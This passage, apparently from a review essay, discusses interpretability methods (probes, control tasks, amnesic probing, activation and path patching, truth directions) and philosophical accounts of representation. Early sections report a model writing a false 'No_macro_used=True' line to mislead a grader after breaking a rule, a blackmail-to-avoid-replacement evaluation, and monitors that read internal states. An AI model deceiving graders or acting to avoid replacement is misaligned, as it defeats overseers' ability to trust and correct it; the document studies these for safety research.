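*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. The first takes a vector from the model under study and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the second's reconstruction is close to the original. Both start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries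 of the text that came before each vector, since otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. The finished pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true. On a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other methods.

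In one check, the researchers edited a description, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own state. In one case, even numbers would earn a reward according to the system prompt, but the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence than an edit that names the desired output, because neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number. In an earlier test, they replaced the planned rhyme word "rabbit" with "mouse", and the edit worked only about half the time.

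The same tool can pick up things that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model declined, and its reasoning didn't mention any suspicion that the situation was artificial. But the tool's descriptions included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No one can check such descriptions directly against what the model represents, but across many transcripts they became less common when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic, as one would expect if they reflected something in the model.

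Companies have practical reasons to want such readers. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety soon, partly because models may do more of their computation outside their written reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Anthropic's monitors now use tools that turn internal activity into text, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

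### The model as a reader of its own output

Every token a model writes becomes part of its next input, which lets early layers use results that later layers computed. Without this, only layers after layer 20 can use a result computed at layer 20, even at later positions in the text, because attention heads read other positions at their own layer. Once the model has written the result as text, the token embedding table puts it into the residual stream before the first layer, where every layer can read it.

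Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 straight away. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the intermediate result 21 reaches the top of the Jacobian lens about 71% of the way through the network, 42 follows roughly 8% later, and 49 appears there only in the final layers. A longer sum might need more steps than there are layers left, but if the model writes "21" first, the next step can begin from the first layer. In the same paper, removing the strongest lens directions while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved school mathematics problems hurt its performance much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, probably because the written text contained the intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to keep in those directions.

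When a network writes something down, the text becomes part of its input, which can make the content explicit for components that could not read it before. At first, however, only the words are explicit. The tokens of "Paris is the capital of France" occupy separate positions, and attention heads have to combine them before any one vector carries the proposition. The proposition is therefore explicit for a human reader before it is explicit for any single component of the model.

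The written text can also lose or distort information in the network's internal state. One token of GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most about 15.6 bits, far less than a vector of 768 numbers can. A model may also write for a different reader, such as a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added the false line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The descriptions of its internal states suggested that the line was there to mislead a grader.

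### Whether a new reader makes a proposition explicit

Attaching a probe to a network doesn't change the vector the probe reads or the weights of any component. Under the definition of "explicit for a reader", the proposition becomes explicit for one more reader and stays as it was for the others. For Baker and colleagues, a format can count as usable by either hypothetical or actual downstream systems. Fitting a probe turns a hypothetical reader into an actual one, but the vector already had the form that lets the probe read it.

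That answer works best for simple readers. A language model that describes vectors has extensive knowledge of its own. If a vector encoded only the words "Volvo B58", a reader with knowledge of buses could still write that Volvo Buses makes it, but the reader would have supplied that proposition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all of their evaluations. As with ordinary probes, a fair test needs a baseline, such as how well the same reader does with the text alone.

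A new reader can also change the answer. Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, and average accuracy rose to 23.7%, from 21.2% when each model generated the most likely token at each step. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Because the probe now affects the answer, it is natural to say that the model and the probe together use the information, although the model alone has no more information than before. Whether that combination should be called the user is a separate problem.

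Even a monitor that a company keeps because its alarms are usually right would be an unusual consumer. It has a function but no matching producer in Millikan's sense, because the states it reads did not develop to inform it.

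## Testing what a component actually reads

A probe can succeed because it has learned the task from its own training examples and uses the vectors only to tell words apart. Better controls on the probe can rule this out. Even then, it's possible that none of the network's own components use what the probe reads. To find out, researchers have to change the vectors and see which components respond.

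### Controls on the probe

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an older language model that is not a transformer, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a *control task*, which gave each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed part of speech, so "cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. This gap suggests how far the probe's success on the real task goes beyond memorising.

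| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising. The control also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

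*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high score on random labels partly reflects the vectors, because the labels depend on the word's identity, which the vectors encode. Its own type of probe scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe learned very little by itself. The objection seems right, though the link between a word and its random label can still come only from the probe's training.

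Researchers still use such controls and now tailor them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

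In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time on a task about whether a count is odd or even, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of chance. Memorisation by the probes can't explain this gap, but the gap would be just as large if no component of the network read the state.

### Removing what the probe found

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from the vectors of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words, to test whether BERT used it. They trained a linear probe for some property on BERT's final vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. Because any deletion can do damage, they also deleted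 the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
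| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Word prediction was about 94% accurate before anything was removed. Removing parts of speech reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce it, although a probe could identify where phrases start with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property.

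BERT may still use phrase boundaries. This experiment tested only whether the word-prediction layer reads them, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier parts of the network may do so. The result also depends on the inputs. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops are small, but they are larger than the drop from random deletion, which was less than half a point.

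A large drop in accuracy may come from losing something that merely correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by restoring the correct label as 32 extra numbers attached to each vector, then retraining the prediction layer. Accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech. It recovered only to 73.8% for grammatical relations between words, where the procedure had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and presumably much information besides those relations.

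When removing a representation doesn't change a network's behavior, the network may have another one that produces the same effect. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a lightning strike at the same moment. Preventing either one would not have saved the house, although both were causes. The researcher may also have removed too little. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test", and one reason it is not is that a second direction may carry the same information. Elazar and colleagues guard against this by training new probes after each deletion, but their method only covers linear readers.

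### Replacing a state for every component or for one

Deleting directions can leave a component with a vector unlike any it normally receives. An alternative is to put in a vector from a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that this technique has several names, among them interchange intervention and causal tracing. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with three runs:

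1. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher records its internal vectors.
2. The model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. The model runs on the Colosseum sentence again, but with the vector at one layer and position replaced by the one from the Eiffel Tower sentence.

If the third run gives "Paris", the replaced vector was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. But every later component received the new vector, directly or through other components. The experiment therefore treats the whole remaining network as a single reader and can't show which part of it read the landmark's location.

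*Path patching* changes only what one component receives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it for GPT-2 small, to test whether a later attention head (the receiver) uses the output of an earlier one (the sender). The researchers ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced the sender's output with its output from a different sentence and held all the other heads at their original outputs. They recorded what the receiver computed. Then they ran the model on the original sentence again, changing only the receiver to its recorded value, and measured the effect on the model's answer.

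In that version, the feed-forward layers between the two heads recompute their outputs, so the receiver may be responding to something a feed-forward layer computed from the sender's output. This is acceptable for tracing a circuit. But "explicit" here means recoverable without further processing by other parts, so a researcher testing whether a content is explicit for the receiver has to hold the feed-forward layers fixed too.

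The two-bit proposition $p$, that exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, shows why. Suppose an early neuron computes $ab$ from the state $(a, b)$. A later component $r$ takes $a$ and $b$ from the state and $ab$ from the neuron, and outputs $a + b - 2ab$. The original state is $(1, 0)$, so $p$ is true and $r$ outputs 1. The researcher replaces this state with $(1, 1)$, which makes $p$ false.

| Replacement | $a + b$ | $ab$ | Output of $r$ |
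|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| For every component | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| For $r$ only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Replacing the state for every component gives 0, which is correct for the new state, so the network as a whole evidently uses $(a, b)$ to work out $p$. Replacing it for $r$ alone gives 2, so $r$ responds to the state, but its output moves in the wrong direction. The proposition is not explicit in $(a, b)$ for $r$, which also needs the neuron's output. A researcher who checked only whether $r$'s output changed would have missed this.

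So a test of whether a proposition is explicit for a component has to change the component's own input, hold everything else fixed, and check that the output becomes what it should be for the changed proposition. Of these methods, only path patching does this. However, as the last row also shows, it can create combinations that can't happen in a normal run, such as $a + b = 2$ with $ab = 0$. Its result also applies only to the inputs tested, since a head that gives the relevant position almost no attention on those inputs may attend to it on others.

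Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. They rewrite the network's computation so that each component that reads a state gets its own copy of it, then change some copies and not others. They applied this to two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In the simplest account, an induction head's queries and values need only the token at their own position, and its keys need only what a previous-token head provides. To test this, they gave each input only that information from the real text and took everything else from unrelated text. They scored the results on a scale where 0% means no better than assuming the two heads don't matter and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example.

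| Input to the induction heads | Simplest account | After adding information from first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| All three together | 28% | 49% |

The added information for queries and values was what the first-layer heads copy from the token at the same position. The keys barely improved, which suggests that they also use tokens further back than the previous one. So the same two heads read different information through different inputs, and they read more than the simplest account describes.

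Testing many paths one at a time is slow. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a faster approximation, attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many replacements from two forward passes and one backward pass.

### The dispute over replacing a single direction

A whole vector carries many contents at once, so researchers often replace only the part of it along one direction. To copy from input $A$ to input $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, they compute

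$$x_B \leftarrow x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that even if the model then behaves as though some fact had changed, it may not normally read the fact from that direction. Their example is a tiny network that turns a number $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher copies from a run with input 5.

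| Direction replaced | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both replacements work perfectly, but in a normal run the output depends on the input only through the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though the output would change if it weren't. The last replacement combines these two coordinates, so a difference in the first pushes the second away from zero and changes the output through a pathway that the network never uses in a normal run.

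Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. They trained a direction in the activity of one feed-forward layer's 3,072 neurons to carry the information about which name came first. Replacing the activity along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output to the stream, and when they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Replacing all of the layer's activity made the preference slightly stronger. They also found a more effective direction after giving the layer random weights, which is hard to explain if the method finds only what a layer has learned.

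A direction trained in the residual stream after the same layer did much better. Replacing it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. Keeping only the part of the direction that the queries of three mover heads can read still gave an effect of 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The directions along which inputs make a network's activity vary will rarely be exactly the ones that later weights respond to, so even a perfectly good direction will have an unread part. Their example is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as genuine, but part of it has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the replacement moves the output only from 1 to 1.8. The genuine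 direction would therefore look like an illusion by Makelov and colleagues' own test.

This counterexample fails, however, because the vector left after the removal is shorter than length 1. Rescaled to $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, it changes the hidden vector to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so nothing is lost. (Wu and colleagues say in a note that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic doesn't support this.) But removing the unread part of the supposedly illusory direction leaves the same vector, because the output reads only one direction. The tiny network therefore can't show either that the test is too strict or that it works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden coordinates makes them swap roles.

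The evidence from GPT-2 is more useful. Wu and colleagues point out that replacing the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the model's preference by almost half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. But the two groups largely agree about where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%.

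Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream at that point that every later component ignores, and neither side disputes this result. But the queries of the three mover heads together read only 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. So calling part of a direction "unread" makes sense only relative to some reader. A successful replacement along one direction is good evidence about a component only if the component's weights respond to that direction and activations vary along it on ordinary inputs. Ideally, the researcher would make the replacement in that component's input alone.

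### From use to content

Suppose an attention head passes this test for a direction that separates capitals from other cities. The head might be reading that Paris is a capital, something closer to the word "capital", or an instruction to copy from this position. Causal evidence alone often doesn't settle which, as Baker and colleagues note about the frog's signal for prey.

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for representation. As Yetman summarises them, a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform a task, and if the activity could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding adds a control on interventions, which is that changing the information about one property should leave probes for other properties about as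 accurate as before. She states this control relative to a downstream system, which could be the rest of the network or a single component, so the criteria fit reader-relativity with little change.

Yetman modifies the first two criteria and drops the third. Representation is tied to a range of behaviour instead of a single task, because a map of Toronto explains how someone makes many different journeys. A driver who stays on highways could also use a map that got only the highways right, so Yetman thinks accuracy and error don't by themselves explain success and failure. Even if that's right, the possibility of error still matters for propositions, because they can be false.

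Yetman's view of probing is harder to accept for single components than for whole networks. Yetman holds that if a small linear probe can extract some information, the network can exploit it, just as an adult can surely follow scavenger hunt clues that a child can follow. This argument compares what two systems could learn to do, but a trained component with fixed weights isn't learning.

One of Yetman's examples comes closer to a proposition. Othello-GPT is a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on the moves of millions of games of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe could read from its vectors whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece, or held the opponent's. When they changed the vectors so that the probe would read one square differently, the model predicted the moves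 that were legal on the altered board. Interpreting the content as an instruction to play a particular move would not explain this, because changing one square changes which moves are legal elsewhere. The content also has the parts of a simple proposition, a square and a property attributed to it, and it can be false.

Even here, whether the model uses the board state depends on the stage of the game. Late in a game, almost every empty square is a legal move, and the model often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board. The board state would then be readable from the vectors but play no part in the choice of move. The experiment also changed the vectors at every layer, so it shows that the rest of the network reads the board state but not which component does.

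Many of the features that researchers find are less like propositions than this. When Templeton and colleagues greatly amplified one direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model generated text about the Golden Gate Bridge out of context, including statements that it was the bridge. The direction is clearly related to the bridge, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it represents a claim about the bridge. Williams and colleagues list as an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

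David Chalmers takes up this gap in "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), arguing that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. His main challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a tool that would record all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Each log entry would need a whole proposition and an attitude towards it. "Golden Gate Bridge" is neither a proposition nor an attitude, and "capital" with a position in the text supplies at most the proposition. If explicitness is relative to a reader, an entry based on a single internal state would also have to specify which component the proposition is explicit for.

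How researchers label a feature affects what they take its content to be. They usually collect the texts that activate the feature most strongly and have a language model describe what the texts have in common. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on the feature's effects. To get the effect-based descriptions, they either amplified the feature and saw which tokens became more likely, or applied the output head to the feature's direction. These descriptions were better at predicting how amplifying the feature changes the model's output. Combining both kinds worked best overall.

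This is a practical version of the disagreement between Neander, who explains a state's content by what the state responds to, and Millikan, who explains it by what the state's consumer needs. But both effect-based methods describe effects on tokens, so they favour contents like "say Paris". For a feature read mainly by an attention head, a better description would specify how the feature changes where the head attends or what it copies.

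### Truth directions under negation

Truth is a natural place to look for propositional content, since only propositions are true or false. In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs", Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as representing a model's beliefs:

- **Accuracy.** The state should generally match the facts in areas where one would expect the model to know them.
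- **Coherence.** It should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity.** It should take the same form across different subjects.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it, in a way appropriate to belief, when producing its output.

Yetman notes that the first three are specific to beliefs, while the last is a looser form of a condition on any representation.

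Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested coherence on a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on six datasets, and the probes were 72% to 97% accurate. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy dropped sharply, and some probes did worse than chance. They concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth. Yetman replies that a correlate can still be informative, since the earliest visual areas of the brain respond to patterns on the retina but still carry information about objects.

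Scores below chance give a clue about what the probes had learned. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), found that truth takes up two dimensions of a model's vectors. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $n$ be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Their description of a statement's vector is roughly

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,g + \tau n\,q$$

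The direction $g$ tracks whether the statement is true. The direction $q$ tracks whether it would be true without the "not". For "Paris is not in France", $\tau$ and $n$ are both −1, so $\tau n$ is 1, and Paris is indeed in France. On ordinary statements $n$ is always 1, the two directions can't come apart, and a probe will tend to learn their sum, $g + q$. If they are at right angles, the probe's score relative to the average is

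$$\tau\,(|g|^2 + |q|^2)\ \text{for ordinary statements}, \qquad \tau\,(|g|^2 - |q|^2)\ \text{for negated ones}$$

When $q$ is longer than $g$, the second score has the wrong sign, so the probe does worse than chance on negated statements while doing well on the rest. The vector may still contain a direction for truth. A linear reader with weights along $g$ alone would be right on both kinds of statement.

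Some earlier component must have computed that direction. Whether a statement is true depends on whether its unnegated form is true and on whether it contains a "not", the same structure as the two-bit proposition $p$. A linear reader cannot recover the answer until those two facts have been combined, which makes truth under negation a good test of explicitness.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found that only some language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models do better, particularly with negation. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller et al., 2025) found that true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording became less like what the model would have seen in training. These findings bear on coherence and uniformity, but they come from probes, so they don't show that a model uses the direction.

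*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) does include evidence that a model uses the truth direction a probe finds. When Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the model's vectors as it processed a false statement, the model tended to label the statement as true. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect on true statements. A probe built from the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements generalised about as well as other kinds, but its direction had a greater effect on the model's answers. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the network depends on what the probe reads.

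Their experiment fits the view that the direction means "this statement is true", but also the view that it means "answer TRUE" when the model has to give a label. Changing the question after the statement could separate the two. If the model has to answer whether the statement is *false*, a direction that represents truth should make "no" more likely, while an instruction to give the positive answer would make "yes" more likely. A direction that represents truth should also affect what the model goes on to infer from the statement, much as changing one square in Othello-GPT changed the legal moves elsewhere.

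Even a direction that passed these tests would make explicit only the property of being true, as with Strawson's "cat". Marks and Tegmark changed the vectors for all later components at once, so their result applies to the rest of the network as a whole. To show that truth is explicit for one attention head, a researcher would have to change the direction only in that head's input and find that the head's output changes in the right way for both ordinary and negated statements.

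## How much of the network counts as the reader, and what follows when readers differ

A single attention head fits the definition of a reader, and so does the whole rest of the network, which was the reader in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. What counts as explicit depends greatly on which one we choose.

Suppose the reader is the entire network. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 when given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", and no other parts are left to do further processing. By the definition, the proposition that the expression equals 49 is then explicit in the text before the model has calculated anything. So is every other fact the model can work out in one pass. "Explicit" would no longer distinguish a look-up table from an adding circuit, since a whole calculator also gets from "2 + 2" to 4 without outside help.

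If the reader is a single neuron with weights like the probe's, it can fire for capitals, which makes the property of being a capital explicit for it. It could even fire only when the vector indicates both Paris and being a capital. But then it would not fire for a sentence about Oslo or for one denying that Paris is a capital, so its output would not distinguish a change of subject from a denial. Most neurons probably do less than this. If all readers are single neurons, hardly any propositions are explicit for any reader.

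There are also many options in between. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward layers and an output head. Even if these 157 components are the smallest units, one could combine them into more than $10^{47}$ different readers.

### Possible limits on size

Kirsh's requirement that a process read the content in constant time can't show that a fact is more explicit at layer 10 of GPT-2 small than at layer 2. A forward pass through the model always makes 24 rounds of updates to the residual stream, whether the model is identifying a word or answering a hard question. The number of multiplications grows with the length of the text, because each head compares a position with all the earlier ones, but it has a fixed limit because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens. The requirement therefore counts everything the model can answer in one pass as explicit in the text. It does usefully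 exclude answers that take more written steps as the problem grows, since each new token needs another pass.

One could instead limit the reader to a single layer. This is still generous, because a layer has thousands of neurons working side by side. Suppose $n$ coordinates of a vector are each 0 or 1, and let $s$ be the number of them that are 1. A feed-forward layer can then compute

$$\operatorname{odd}(s) = [s]_+ - 2[s-1]_+ + 2[s-2]_+ - 2[s-3]_+ + \dots$$

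where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For $s = 3$ this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and for $s = 4$ it gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. Each term takes one neuron, so (ignoring normalisation) 768 neurons are enough to tell whether an odd number of 768 coordinates are 1. GPT-2's layers have four times as many. Nobody would call this fact explicit in a page of 768 ones and zeros.

Layers also differ between models. In GPT-2, the feed-forward part of a layer reads a vector that already includes the results of that layer's attention heads. In Pythia, the heads and the feed-forward part work in parallel on the same vector. A computation that uses an attention head and then a neuron therefore fits into one layer of GPT-2 but takes two in Pythia.

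A single head or neuron is a more principled unit, because each has its own nonlinear step and so can't simply be merged with its neighbours. But some operations are spread over parts of several heads, and groups of heads can share a job. Someone who cares about consumers might therefore prefer the smallest part with its own function, wherever its boundaries lie. However, gradient descent adjusts every weight according to that weight's own effect on the error. By this standard, even a single weight could have a function, though it only multiplies one number by another.

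To avoid this result, we have to require more of a consumer than having been trained. Some philosophers of neuroscience have proposed stronger requirements for consumers in the brain, but under these requirements the consumer tends to be the whole animal.

### Senders and receivers in the brain

In 2012, the philosopher Rosa Cao argued that a receiver of meaningful signals must be competent, meaning that it can obtain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A single neuron has little competence, because it can act only on other neurons and the cells that support them. Most groups of sensory neurons can't move muscles either. Cao concluded that signalling between single neurons is at best weakly semantic, and that representing the outside world requires a receiver the size of the organism.

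Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a related doubt in 2013. In animal communication, it is clear who sends and who receives, as when one monkey calls and another climbs a tree. But each neuron in the brain affects some neurons and responds to others. The same firing could count as a signal, as receiving one, or as sending another, depending on how one divides up the network. Transformers raise the same problem, because nearly every component reads a vector that many others have written to and then adds to it.

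Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, quotes both philosophers and replies that the problem is less general than it seems. If a brain contains mechanisms A, B and C, one can ask whether the receiver is A alone, A and B together, or all three. Neuroscientists already use evidence to debate such questions. For example, they disagree about whether the occipital face area passes early results to the fusiform face area or the other way round. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still recognise that something is a face, which counts against the view that this area has to come first.

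Artiga's second example is directly about the size of the receiver. Gauthier and colleagues trained people to identify unfamiliar objects called Greebles. Afterwards, the supposed face area no longer responded significantly more to faces than to Greebles, which suggested that it processes whatever a person has become expert at. Defenders of a dedicated face area answered that a neighbouring region responds to bodies, and that the critics had measured the two together. In Artiga's terms, the critics had chosen too large a receiver.

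This is a good reply to the claim that any choice would be arbitrary. But the researchers separated the two regions by what each responds to, so they had to ask about faces before they could say how large the receiver was. If they had asked about bodies, they would have picked out a different region. The example therefore supports the view that each content has a definite receiver, but it gives no reason to expect all receivers to be the same size.

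Many connections do not by themselves prevent a proposition from being explicit. Artiga describes a model by Brian Skyrms with four possible situations, two senders and one receiver. One sender can tell only whether the situation is among the first two, and the other only whether it is odd-numbered. Only the two signals together identify the situation, and Skyrms gives evidence that natural selection can produce a receiver that responds correctly to the pair. So "this is situation 2" can be explicit for the receiver in the two signals together without being explicit in either. An attention head or neuron that combines the outputs of several earlier components could be in the same position as this receiver.

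Cao's demand for competence is harder to meet, because a head gains nothing by responding well once training stops. If a receiver must be able to pursue its own rewards, no component of a trained language model is one, and the whole model may not be one either. A component's dependence on others is not the obstacle. In Artiga's example, the gallbladder has the function of storing bile, although this helps only if the liver and intestine also work. Training likewise measures how a change in one head's output would affect the error, even if that effect passes through twenty later layers.

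The demand may be too strong. Rathkopf's *What kind of information is brain information?* calls it an oversimplification to say that semantic information belongs only to high levels of organisation in the brain. Cao's argument also concerns whether a neuron's signals have content about the outside world. A neuron whose signals lack such content may still distinguish two patterns of activity. Once something else has given those patterns their content, that ability is what explicitness for a reader requires.

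### What makes a consumer active

The philosopher Patrick Butlin proposed a less demanding condition in 2020. Butlin begins with the worry that Millikan's requirement of a producer and a consumer seems too easy to meet. In a flintlock pistol, pulling the trigger makes a flint strike steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The spark has something like a producer and a consumer, but it would be odd to say that it represents to the powder that someone has pulled the trigger. Similarly, when the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus releases the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. Calling vasopressin a representation of concentrated blood adds little to explaining how the mechanism works.

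An ant that detects an alarm chemical rushes towards the source, but it can make the same movements for many other reasons. A honeybee that smells a familiar flower in the hive may fly to where those flowers grow, depending on what it remembers. It can also fly there without having smelled the flower. We can therefore explain how the bee flies separately from how the scent helps it fly to the right place, whereas the corresponding explanations for the kidneys are the same.

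Butlin turns this difference into the *separate mechanisms condition*, which compares the narrowest mechanism whose function includes responding to the state with the narrowest mechanism that generates one of the resulting behaviours. The condition holds if neither is part of the other, though they may share components. In the ant, the part that detects the chemical is separate from the part that produces running. In the kidneys, the receptors for vasopressin belong to the mechanism that reabsorbs water, so the condition fails.

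Being able to produce the same behaviour in response to other inputs doesn't make a consumer more active. Butlin imagines a second organ that releases a hormone much like vasopressin. The kidneys would then respond to two hormones, but they would be no more active than before.

The condition is harder to apply inside the brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex can represent how rewarding an outcome would be, and other areas combine these values with knowledge of what each action leads to. If the relevant behaviour is calculating a value for each action, the condition may not hold, because a single subsystem may both respond to the outcome values and produce the result. If the behaviour is the person's eventual movement, the condition holds, because separate systems choose the action and carry it out. The condition therefore fits the behaviour of a whole organism better than the work of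 its internal subsystems. However, Butlin offers it as a sufficient condition, so a subsystem that fails it might still use representations.

A neuron in a transformer looks more like the kidneys than the ant, because the neuron that responds to a vector is also the mechanism that generates the response. Entropy neurons produce a signal that lowers a model's confidence, and the normalisation that responds to this signal is likewise part of what generates the token probabilities.

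An attention head has two partly separate jobs, choosing where to attend and copying information from there. In the sentences about John and Mary, the inhibition signal affects where a mover head attends, while the head's value and output matrices could copy a name from any position that receives attention, whatever the reason. A signal that directs the head's attention therefore comes close to meeting the condition, but a feature that the head merely copies does not, since the matrices that respond to the feature also generate the copy. One could object that the two halves of a head are not real mechanisms with functions of their own. Elhage and colleagues showed that one can hold the attention weights fixed while the content varies, which is some evidence against this objection but not evidence about why training produced the two halves.

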